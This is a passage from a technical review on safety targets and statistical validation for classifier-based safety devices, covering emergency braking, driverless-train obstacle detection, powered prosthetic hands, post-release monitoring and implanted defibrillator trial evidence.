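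tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour = tolerable rate of harm / (P(exposure) × P(not controllable) × P(severe enough))

Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. The hazardous behaviour is braking because of a false positive. It can cause a rear-end collision, which is neither harmless nor generally avoidable, so the maker has to set a criterion. The example requires that the car brakes falsely no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The benchmark is the average distance between such collisions:

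distance per collision = total distance driven per year / rear-end collisions per year

If drivers in a country cover 800 billion kilometres a year and have 400,000 rear-end collisions, the car is allowed to brake falsely at most once every 2 million kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h, that is once every 40,000 hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. A safety factor can make this limit stricter, and another factor accounts for collisions in which the driver in front had a good reason to brake.

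This benchmark is cautious because it treats every false braking as a collision. If only one false braking in 100 causes a crash, the criterion is 100 times stricter than equal numbers of crashes would require. Betschinske and colleagues also point to an error in the other direction. The example appears to justify the criterion by the collisions the system prevents, but emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision.

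Putze and colleagues criticise the standard for leaving "hazardous behaviour" undefined and for using "acceptance criterion" sometimes for harm and sometimes for behaviour or hazards. For the powered hand, the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour for harm and 10⁻⁴ an hour for hazardous behaviour, so a team that confused the two would set a target 1,000 times too strict or too loose. Putze and colleagues also note that the standard's definition of "harm" covers people but not property.

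A system can meet its safety target on average and still be dangerous in some situations. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers divide the overall criterion among classes of scenario and give each its own validation target. A car might then have separate limits for false braking in tunnels and in low sun.

### A calculation for driverless trains

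In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) applied a top-down target to the freight train with two camera channels from the previous section. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ an hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They limited the calculation to speeds up to 120 km/h because they knew of no reliable failure figures for camera systems on faster trains.

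Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. An obstacle or a degraded camera image is assumed to occur twice a day, and each channel is assumed to miss 4% of these. If the channels err independently, the chance that both miss is 0.04², or 0.16%. The final design combines three such modules and stops the train unless all three agree that the track is clear.

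| Design | Chance of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

One module falls short of the target by a factor of about 1,300, and three beat it by a factor of about 290. (*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, the earlier version of the study, gave 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) The 4% is an assumption, though not an especially optimistic one. Published results suggested to the researchers that neither kind of channel missed fewer than 2% at the time.

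The result depends almost entirely on the channels missing obstacles independently, since it multiplies the miss rates of six channels that all use cameras. If a train meets two obstacles a day, a target of 10⁻⁷ an hour allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle only once in about 830,000 obstacles. One train would take more than 1,100 years to meet that many. If one obstacle in 10,000 is of a kind that no channel recognises, the train's rate of missed obstacles is 83 times the target.

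Peleska and colleagues would test for independence by identifying the pixels that led each channel to its answer on each test image, then checking whether the two sets are related. This could reveal two channels that have learned the same shortcut. But channels can rely on different parts of an image and still both fail in poor light, so passing the test is weaker evidence of independence than directly counting the images both channels miss.

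The calculation covers only missed obstacles, because a stopped train is in its safe state and false positives reduce only availability. The design that keeps the miss rate low also causes extra stops. If each of the six channels produced one separate false positive a day, the train would make about six needless emergency stops a day. The researchers suggest that better channels could allow two out of three modules to decide, which would avoid some of these stops.

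### Standards for AI in safety functions

The older standards gave little guidance on classifiers. *Safety through Machine Learning Applications* (Jacobs, 2018) compared IEC 61508 and the risk-management standard ISO 31000 with the properties of machine learning, and found that neither dealt with wrong predictions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a way to correct faults, and recommends against this use at SIL 2 and above.

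ISO and IEC's 2024 technical report, TR 5469, distinguishes AI components that engineers can assess fully under existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods exist. According to a summary by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the report advises that some traditional evidence, such as the share of program code that tests have exercised, reveals little about a learned model. Developers should therefore rely on safeguards in the system's architecture, robust training methods and monitoring during operation.

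As a technical report, TR 5469 can only inform. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. In September 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues still listed TS 22440 as under development and described TR 5469 as interim guidance. They also judged that existing laws and standards give no clear guidelines for using AI in safety-critical railway functions.

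ISO published PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, and covers wrong model outputs, systematic faults and random hardware faults.

The National Academies' report notes that a 5% error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while some critical subsystems need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose because the first rate is per image and the second is normally per hour. Using the same unit for both makes the gap wider. At 36,000 decisions an hour, 10⁻⁹ failures an hour would mean less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision.

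The National Academies committee concludes that designers should expect perception errors and plan for them. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can. The committee also recommends verifying accuracy separately for each scenario, because training tends to reduce the average error at the expense of rare situations. A detector could therefore meet its overall target but fail in the conditions where a mistake does the most harm.

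### Failure rates for errors that are not random

Some safety engineers object to applying failure bands to classifiers at all, because the bands were calculated for random hardware faults. Resistors wear out unpredictably and more or less independently, and records from thousands of them give a failure rate. A classifier doesn't wear out. If it misclassifies an image, it will normally make the same mistake when it receives that image again, and so will an identical copy. Its errors therefore resemble bugs in ordinary software, which engineers call systematic faults.

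Standards control systematic faults mainly by prescribing how engineers specify, write and check software. According to the National Academies, these methods generally don't suit machine learning, because a learned model has no detailed specification to check it against. Under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults. Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that the train's obstacle detector can't be certified under existing railway standards alone.

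One reply is that the inputs are random even if the classifier isn't. Low sun or a reflective truck appears at unpredictable times, so false activations still have a rate per hour. ISO 21448 allows for this with a further factor, "occurrence", which is the probability of meeting the conditions that trigger the error. An injury is also no less harmful when its cause is systematic, so the tolerable rate of harm should cover both systematic and random faults.

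This reply justifies a target for the whole device, but the measured rate then applies only to surroundings like those of the measurement. Suppose a car brakes falsely when low sun blinds its camera. If the sun does this for 1% of driving time in one region and 5% in another, these false activations will be five times as frequent in the second region. Heat also makes resistors fail sooner, but engineers know roughly how much sooner.

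Designers can avoid part of the problem by relying on conventional parts for most of the risk reduction. If a mechanical limiter keeps a hand's grip too weak to break a finger, engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often the limiter fails. The classifier's target can then be much less strict.

Peleska and colleagues would instead certify most of the train's control system under the railway standards and assess the obstacle detector under ISO 21448 and UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. Both of these allow a safety argument to include the errors that remain after imperfect training. UL 4600 has no numerical levels, so the researchers still take their limit of 10⁻⁷ from SIL 3.

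Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a wider trend for new technologies, from detailed conformity with a standard towards safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their templates require developers to list and answer reasons for doubting each claim. For the train, one such reason would be that all six channels might miss the same object.

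Peleska and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such a detector could already be certified for slow freight trains. In September 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reported that railways were still using AI only in non-safety-critical applications.

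## Showing by test that the target is met

A maker that limits a powered hand to 10⁻⁴ false closures an hour has to show that the hand stays within the limit. A test of 1,000 hours without a false closure isn't enough, because a hand that closes falsely once every 1,000 hours on average, ten times the limit, would pass it 37% of the time.

### The rule of three

If false activations occur at random at a constant rate of F per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

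P(none) = e^(−F × T)

This chance falls to 5% when F × T reaches 3. A device with a rate above 3/T would run for T hours without a false activation less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/T the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

Showing that the rate of false closures is below 10⁻⁴ an hour takes 30,000 hours of use without a false closure. A hundred wearers who each use the hand ten hours a day would reach that in a month. Showing that the hand meets the injury target of 10⁻⁷ an hour takes 30 million hours without a serious injury, which would take the same wearers 82 years. Makers therefore test the rate of false closures instead. They then need separate evidence that at most one false closure in 1,000 causes a serious injury. By the same rule, that takes 3,000 false closures without a serious injury, and most of these closures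 would have to be staged with artificial fingers.

### If a false activation occurs during the test

Suppose the hand closes falsely once in 30,000 hours. The point estimate is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, a third of the limit. But a hand with a true rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour would close falsely at most once in 20% of tests this long, so the test hasn't shown that the hand meets the target. With one false closure, the upper bound is 4.74/T, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is above the limit.

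The factor of 4.74 comes from *Exponential life distribution (or HPP model) tests*, part of the statistics handbook published by NIST, the US standards institute. The table applies factors from the same source to the hand. The last column shows the chance that a hand twice as good as required would pass.

| False closures allowed | Hours needed | Chance that a hand at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
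| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

The shortest test fails most good hands, so a maker must either pay for more hours of testing or build a hand far better than the target. The maker also has to choose a row of the table before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 hours without a false closure, but extends the test to 47,400 hours when one occurs, a hand exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing overall instead of 5%.

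Some programmes accept less confidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence centre for test statistics, describes a "three times rule" under which testers run a system for three times the required interval between failures and allow at most one failure. This gives 80% confidence, so a system exactly at the limit has a one in five chance of passing.

The same caution applies when a device seems to miss its target. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that an estimated failure rate of 0.003 doesn't by itself establish that the true rate exceeds 0.001. If the true rate were 0.001, three or more failures in 1,000 runs would happen about 8% of the time, but 30 or more in 10,000 runs would almost never happen.

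### Separate samples for the two errors

Idle hours contain no demands, so the maker tests for missed detections by counting demands instead of hours. If a device detects all of n demands, its miss rate is below 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing recall above 99% takes 300 demands without a miss, and showing recall above 99.9% takes 3,000.

In 30,000 hours of use, a prosthetic hand that its wearer closes ten times an hour has to respond 300,000 times, while an automatic emergency brake needed once every 10,000 hours has to respond only three times. The brake's maker therefore has to stage the rest of the tests with dummies on a track. These staged runs can't also count as idle hours, when the device should not activate, because a track with an obstacle every few minutes differs too much from ordinary driving. Defibrillator tests likewise have separate confidence limits for rhythms that need a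 shock and those that don't.

Both tests have to use the same threshold and persistence check. Otherwise a maker could pass one test with a setting that rarely triggers the device and the other with a setting that triggers it easily, and no single device would have passed both.

### Many hours from few people

NIST's handbook treats ten units running for 100 hours each as equivalent to one unit running for 1,000 hours. This holds only if all units have the same constant failure rate, but people who wear a device differ much more than factory tools do.

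Suppose the hand closes falsely once in 100 hours for one wearer in 20, perhaps because of how their muscles are positioned, and never for anyone else. The average rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, five times the limit. If ten wearers each test the hand for 3,000 hours, there is a 60% chance that none of them is affected, and the test would then record no false closures in 30,000 hours. Testing 100 wearers for 300 hours each takes the same total time but has a 99.4% chance of including at least one affected wearer, who would have about three false closures.

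Repeated measurements on the same people also shrink the sample for recall. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of measurements, m the number per person and ρ the correlation between measurements on the same person. If ten people make 30 attempts each and ρ is 0.2, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as 44 independent ones. If there are no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is then 6.8% instead of 1%.

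False activations can also come in runs. If a loose electrode can cause 20 false closures in an afternoon, 30,000 hours of testing without a false closure show only that such afternoons happen less than once in 10,000 hours. The rate of false closures could still be as high as 20 in 10,000 hours.

### The case against relying on tests

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't show that a failure rate is very low. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a single unit on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely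 afford more than ten.

Developers had hoped to do better with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures found and fixed so far. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six programs. In the first program, the chance of a wrong output per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

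Faster testing helps only systems that take inputs slowly in normal use. Testing a system that normally takes one input a day would take about 1.3 years at ten inputs a second. That speed saves no time for a device that already makes ten decisions a second. Modern computers can replay sensor recordings much faster, but somebody has to collect the recordings in real time, and replaying the same 1,000 hours thirty times isn't equivalent to testing on 30,000 hours of different recordings.

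Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what a clean test should lead an observer to believe. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the next t hours will be clean after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. For the same chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours, an observer has to see 10⁹ first. A good record with earlier products adds little. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects, similar reasoning puts the chance of success in the next one at only 11/12, or 92%.

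According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, but another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Butler and Finelli apply their argument only to rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour and class rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ as moderate. The hand's limit of 10⁻⁴ is in the moderate range and can easily be tested. For most devices in this range, the harder problem is ensuring that the test hours resemble real use.

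### Prior evidence

One reply is that engineers always start with some opinion. Bayesian statistics lets them combine earlier evidence with test results, but this often reduces testing time only modestly. In NIST's worked example, engineers want 80% confidence that equipment runs for an average of 500 hours between failures, and they allow two failures during the test. Without prior evidence, they need 2,140 hours of testing. Their shared judgement that an average of 600 hours is likely and one below 250 is very unlikely reduces this to 1,756 hours, or 18% less.

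A critic can always ask where the prior came from. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks assessors for only the beliefs they can justify and then computes the lowest confidence consistent with them. Suppose an assessor has confidence a that the rate is no higher than F₀, which is well below the limit F₁. After T clean hours, a version of their formula for rates per hour gives

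lowest confidence = a × e^(−F₀T) / (a × e^(−F₀T) + (1 − a) × e^(−F₁T))

The formula assigns the assessor's remaining doubt to a rate just above the limit, where a bad device is most likely to pass the test. For the hand, F₁ is 10⁻⁴. If F₀ is 10⁻⁶ and the assessor starts out 90% confident, about 7,500 clean hours are enough for 95% confidence, a quarter of the number required by the rule of three. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 29,700 hours, almost as many as under the rule of three. One who starts at 99% needs no test at all, so the amount of testing depends heavily on the starting confidence.

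A single error can undo the confidence gained from error-free operation. Salako and Muhammad consider a classifier that decides when a self-driving car's safety monitor should intervene. If the assessor can't rule out that a good classifier would practically never make one of the two types of error, one error of that type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If there is evidence that even good classifiers occasionally make both types, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one case, after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and one error, the classifier needed about 10¹³ more correct decisions to recover. At ten decisions a second, that is about 32,000 years of operation, which would have to be spread across a very large fleet.

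If the log had recorded only "one failure" without its type, an assessor would have calculated a figure about a thousand times lower. Leaving out the type of error therefore makes the assessment too optimistic, even with a method designed to be cautious. Developers should log false positives and misses separately.

Salako and Muhammad also relaxed the assumption that successive decisions are independent. Confidence then rose with the first failure-free data but eventually fell towards zero, because a long failure-free run may only mean that easy conditions persisted. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a Bayesian method that estimates a learned component's failure probability separately for each situation. This keeps many easy hours from hiding a few difficult ones, but each situation needs enough data of its own.

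### Simulation, staged release and simpler parts

Simulation can supply 30 million hours, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. The National Academies list the difference between simulated and real data as one of the main reasons learned components perform worse in use. A simulator also contains only the causes of error that someone thought to include, so finding a false activation in simulation is more convincing evidence than finding none.

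Concentrating a test on difficult conditions, on a track or in a simulator, can reduce the hours needed. If a car brakes falsely only in low sun, and low sun makes up 1% of driving, then 300 hours in low sun without a false activation put an upper bound of 0.01 an hour on the rate there and 10⁻⁴ an hour on the overall rate. Ordinary driving would take 100 times as many hours to establish the same overall bound. The calculation depends on knowing that the car never brakes falsely in the other 99% of driving.

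Makers can also collect evidence after sale by releasing a device in stages. In Salako and Muhammad's scheme, called confidence bootstrapping, a small fleet runs first and each clean period justifies a larger fleet. The steps have to be small. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, for an observer without prior evidence, a next stage one tenth as long as all clean use so far has a 91% chance of being clean, while one ten times as long has a 9% chance. Staged release limits the number of people at risk while the rate is uncertain, but it exposes the first users to a device that hasn't yet been shown to meet its target. It can also expose bystanders, who, unlike users, usually can't agree to the risk.

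Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the surroundings so that no complex software needs an extremely low failure rate. They cite guidelines for British nuclear plants, under which a safety assessment could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety systems had to provide the rest of the risk reduction. The mechanical limiter on a powered hand's grip follows the same principle.

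### Test conditions and real use

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example of how the choice of test set changes the result. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. With the proportions of cats and dogs found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by those proportions.

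Wiesbrock proposes describing a device's surroundings as a structured list of conditions with a probability for each, then drawing test cases in those proportions. He works this out for driverless trains, where the conditions include weather, track, signals and crossings. Common ways of choosing tests, such as covering every combination of conditions once, don't give an error rate because they ignore how often each combination occurs. Weighting the tests doesn't account for conditions missing from the list.

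Tests of devices that read the body often use unrepresentative people and signals. Researchers tend to test on healthy volunteers, who are easy to recruit and can follow instructions for an hour. A patient may have tremor, spasms, weak muscles or medication that changes the signal, and may tire sooner. In a laboratory, a technician fits the electrodes carefully, while at home the wearer fits them in a hurry and sweats under them all day. A change of signal alone raised the error rate tenfold when researchers tried the brain-implant seizure classifier on scalp recordings.

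Tests with staged demands probably overstate the recall a device will have in use, because a volunteer who is waiting for a cue makes a clean, deliberate movement, and a dummy on a test track stands in full view. False activations during open use are even harder to stage, because their causes include objects and habits that the developers did not anticipate.

The National Academies add that some learned components rely on coincidental clues. One system distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. It would do well on any test set with the same coincidence, however large, so they recommend changing backgrounds and other irrelevant details to see whether the system's answer changes. They also conclude that developers can't check before release whether their examples of unfamiliar inputs represent those the device will meet.

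### Retraining

Retraining the classifier produces a new device, and the clean hours recorded on the old one may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini argue that an ordinary bug fix can likewise introduce a new fault of any size, and they see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure. Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict their results to the period between significant updates, and they count a changed threshold as a possible cause of a new failure rate.

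A manufacturer that updates every month has 30 days to test each version, so the rule of three sets a minimum number of wearers. If each wears the device ten hours a day, showing a rate of no more than 10⁻⁴ false closures an hour takes 100 wearers, and showing 10⁻⁷ takes 100,000. Small manufacturers can reach 100 wearers, but to show the lower rate they would have to update less often or find other evidence.

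Replaying old recordings through the new version recovers some of the evidence. If the device did nothing for 30,000 recorded hours, the maker can count how often the new classifier would have acted. Replay gives poor evidence about what happens after an action, because the sensors recorded a device that stayed still. The recordings are also weaker evidence about a version that developers trained or chose using them, because that version is already fitted to them.

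### Monitoring after release

After release, the number of hours grows far beyond any test, but the maker sees only part of what happens. Complaints depend on three quantities:

complaints = F × hours of use × share reported

Suppose a carmaker receives 500 complaints about false braking in a year, during which a million cars each drive 400 hours. If drivers report every event, the rate is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 20 times lower than the limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the earlier braking example. If they report one event in a hundred, the rate is five times higher than the limit. Without the hours of use, the carmaker cannot calculate even this range, and 500 complaints about a popular car may reflect a lower rate than 50 about a rare one.

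Complaints can still reveal a kind of error that no test included. A sudden rise after an update is a good reason to investigate, although news coverage can also cause a rise, as with complaints about phantom braking. Complaints are a poor guide to missed detections, because a driver who hits something may not know that the car should have braked.

Device logs record the hours and the number of activations, but not whether each activation was needed. When a monitor lets a car continue, what happens next usually shows whether that was right, but braking changes what happens next. As Salako and Muhammad put it, "a safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show braking was necessary". Analysts have to use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model.

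A large US trial of connected cars recorded vehicle data ten times a second along with video, so that analysts could later sort alerts into valid, false and missed. A manufacturer can review a random sample of its own devices' activations in the same way. If a fleet logs 10,000 activations and reviewers judge 240 of a random 300 to be false, then about 80% of all activations were false, give or take five percentage points. Estimating missed detections also requires samples from times when the device did nothing, but many devices save data only when they act.

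Logs can also make a device look safer than it is. A wearer whose hand misfires every day may stop wearing it, and its hours then drop out of later logs. The average misfire rate across the hands still in use falls even though no hand has improved. The maker should therefore follow everyone who received a device and record when and why any of them stopped using it.

Recalls are the least useful source for estimating a rate. A recall notice usually gives the number of devices that might have a fault, not the number of times the fault occurred or the hours of use. Whether a recall happens depends on how severe the harm is, how easily investigators can trace it to the device and how actively the regulator looks. A device with no recalls may be safe, or too few people may use it for anyone to have noticed a pattern.

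## Medical devices: defibrillators, insulin pumps and brain stimulators

Few devices have better outcome data than implanted defibrillators, because researchers have randomly assigned patients to different trigger settings and counted unneeded treatments and deaths. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire running into the heart. It checks every heartbeat for years and can give a shock within seconds. Its detector consists mostly of rules that engineers wrote by hand and doctors can adjust, but they produce false activations and missed detections just as a trained classifier does.

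### Detection rules in implanted defibrillators

The defibrillator has to detect two rhythms that start in the heart's lower chambers. In ventricular fibrillation, the chambers quiver and pump no blood, and without a shock the patient usually dies within minutes. In ventricular tachycardia, they beat too fast, which may be fatal or may stop by itself. Most false activations come from fast rhythms that start in the upper chambers, such as atrial fibrillation, and don't need a shock.

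*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) describes the rules that determine when a defibrillator treats a fast heart rhythm. The heart rate must first exceed a set limit for a set time. The device then checks for signs that the rhythm is harmless. Ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly, whereas exercise raises the heart rate gradually. Ventricular tachycardia is also regular, unlike atrial fibrillation, and it changes the shape of the electrical signal. One manufacturer's devices compare the last eight beats with a stored example of the patient's normal beat, and withhold treatment if at least three of them match it by a set percentage, normally 70%. Lowering that percentage prevents more false activations but causes the device to miss more real ventricular tachycardias.

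At the highest heart rates, devices typically skip these checks and treat at once. A rhythm that fast is more likely to be fibrillation, and missing it is more likely to be fatal, so under the expected-cost rule the device should act on weaker evidence.

Most ICDs can also deliver a milder treatment called antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of rapid and usually painless pulses that can interrupt a tachycardia. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reports that in one trial pacing stopped about three quarters of the tachycardias between 188 and 250 beats a minute, sparing those patients an immediate shock.

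### Trials of slower triggers

MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming an ICD and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. In the table, "inappropriate therapy" means any shock or pacing for a rhythm other than ventricular tachycardia or ventricular fibrillation.

| Arm | When the device treats | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
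|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds; 200 or more after 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | 200 or more after 2.5 seconds; slower rhythms only recorded | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 170–199 after 60 seconds; 200–249 after 12 seconds; 250 or more after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 4.3% |

Ursaru, Costache and colleagues (2022) later used the delayed arm's settings for their own patients in *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. The high-rate arm had a hazard ratio of 0.21 for inappropriate therapy and 0.45 for death, compared with conventional programming. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, so patients in the high-rate arm died at a little under half the rate of those with conventional programming. Fleeman and Aleong describe the 0.21 figure as a reduction in shocks,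 but it includes pacing, which made up most of the inappropriate therapy.

The new settings also reduced treatment of real ventricular rhythms. Devices treated such rhythms in 22% of patients in the conventional arm, 9% in the high-rate arm and 6% in the delayed arm. Deaths did not rise, as they would have if the untreated rhythms had been lethal. De Sensi and colleagues report from a later analysis of the trial that many of these rhythms stopped by themselves during the longer wait. Many activations under conventional programming were therefore unnecessary, even though the device had classified the rhythm correctly. An engineer who counts every ventricular tachycardia as a demand will overestimate both the demand rate and the harm from a lower recall.

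ADVANCE III tested a k-out-of-n persistence check. The usual setting required 18 fast beats out of the last 24, and the longer one required 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 beats take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9. The longer check cut the rate of treatments by 37% without making patients faint more often. An earlier study, PREPARE, also used longer detection and less aggressive settings. In the first year, 9% of its patients received a shock, compared with 17% of a control group. PREPARE took its controls from earlier studies instead of assigning patients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

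A rough calculation suggests that waiting a few extra seconds does little harm. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, cite evidence that each minute's delay in treating fibrillation lowers the chance of survival by 10% to 12% if nobody gives chest compressions. At that rate, an extra 3.6 seconds lowers it by about 0.7%. The evidence comes from delays of minutes outside hospital, so the rate may not hold exactly for seconds, but by this estimate waiting does far less harm than missing the rhythm altogether.

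### How often false shocks happen

In trials from the early 2000s, 13% to 17% of patients received at least one false shock. Fleeman and Aleong cite a meta-analysis of 16 trials published between 2002 and 2015, in which the average rate was 6.4% a year and fell over time. In a later study of devices with several improved checks, the rate was 1.9% a year.

A false shock rate of 1.9% a year is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, or one false shock in about 53 years of use. At 70 heartbeats a minute, that is one in roughly two billion heartbeats. If regulators treated a false shock as a dangerous failure under IEC 61508, this rate would fall within SIL 1, the least demanding level. Reaching this rate took decades of changes to the rules and settings.

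More recent figures are lower still. *Improved outcomes of cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator* (Yokoshiki, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of Japanese heart-failure patients whose devices combined a defibrillator with a pacemaker. The share who had inappropriate therapy within a year fell from 4.1% of those who received the device in 2011–2015 to 0.9% of those who received it in 2018–2021. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the hazard ratio was 0.24. The researchers think doctors had adopted the settings from MADIT-RIT, which is plausible, but the registry didn't record settings, and the devices had probably improved too. The registry also had follow-up data for only about a quarter of patients in each period, so the exact rates are uncertain.

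De Sensi and colleagues' review, published in October 2026, covers wearable defibrillators, which patients use for a few months while doctors decide whether they need an implant. In a German study of 19,598 patients, 105 (0.5%) received a false shock during about two months of wear. About 1.3% received needed treatment, so around seven in ten treated patients had a dangerous rhythm. The proportion was nearly the same in two smaller studies, one with 20 patients correctly shocked and 9 falsely shocked, and the other with 18 and 8.

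Wearable defibrillators reduce false shocks partly by sounding an alarm before each shock, so that the patient can press a button to stop it. In a European study of 781 patients, 22 patients stopped a total of 47 shocks this way. Of those episodes, 23 were false alarms from the heart's upper chambers, and 24 were real ventricular tachycardias in patients who were still conscious. Pressing the button showed that the patient was conscious, which the heart signal alone can't show. It didn't prove that all 24 real tachycardias were harmless, because a conscious patient can still get worse.

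### Wearing the device

The VEST trial shows how much a wearable defibrillator's protection depends on patients wearing it. The trial assigned 1,524 patients to the device soon after a heart attack, and 25 of them died of what a committee judged to be a heart-rhythm problem. Only nine of the 25 were wearing the device at the time. It shocked four of the nine, who later died anyway, and recorded no shockable rhythm in the other five. A better classifier would probably have saved few of the 25, but more consistent wear might have saved some of the 16 who didn't have the device on. In the effective-recall formula, the largest loss came from the share of demands with the device on.

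In VEST, all 20 patients who received an appropriate shock initially returned to a better rhythm, but six of them died within 90 days. In DINAMIT, a trial of early ICD implants after heart attacks, deaths from rhythm problems fell from 29 to 12, but total deaths hardly changed because more patients in the ICD group died of other causes. A developer who counted each correct shock as a life saved would therefore set C_FN too high for these patients and choose too low a threshold.

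### Whether false shocks cause deaths

People who receive false shocks die sooner on average. In one cohort that Fleeman and Aleong cite, a single false shock was associated with a hazard ratio for death of 1.6, and five with 3.7. The shocks might damage the heart, or they might be more common in sicker people, because atrial fibrillation causes many false shocks and is also a sign of worse heart disease.

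A study of 1,411 patients helped separate these explanations by comparing false shocks with different causes. Patients who received several shocks because of atrial fibrillation had a higher risk of death (hazard ratio 1.4), but patients who received false shocks because of a faulty wire did not. A wire can break as easily in a fairly healthy patient as in a sick one, so this suggests that illness explains much of the association between false shocks and death.

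*Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy* (Streitner, Herrmann and colleagues, 2013) followed 561 patients for a median of about four years and found no significant link between false shocks and death. Only 51 patients had a false shock, and mortality was 1.4 percentage points higher among them. The study had little power to detect differences below five percentage points, about a fifth of the overall mortality of 24%. It also excluded anyone who died within 24 hours of a shock, so it could not detect immediate deaths from shocks.

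MADIT-RIT provides the strongest evidence of direct harm, because random assignment balances illness between the arms, but false shocks can hardly explain its result. Fleeman and Aleong put the probability of a false shock in the trial at 5%, and Yokoshiki and colleagues give 2% for the high-rate arm, a figure that appears to cover shocks without pacing. Even if every false shock that the new settings prevented would have been fatal, the settings would have saved only about three patients in 100, and the actual difference in deaths was 3.4 in 100. Unneeded pacing may have done some of the harm, and chance may have enlarged the difference, since only 50 people died in the two arms combined. ADVANCE III found no clear reduction in deaths.

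False shocks seem to be mainly a marker of illness, though these studies can't rule out a smaller direct effect. Either way, there are good reasons to limit them, because a shock is painful, can be traumatic and leads to further tests. In a cohort of 10,266 patients, 51% of those who had a false shock then had a coronary angiogram, in which a doctor threads a tube into the arteries of the heart.

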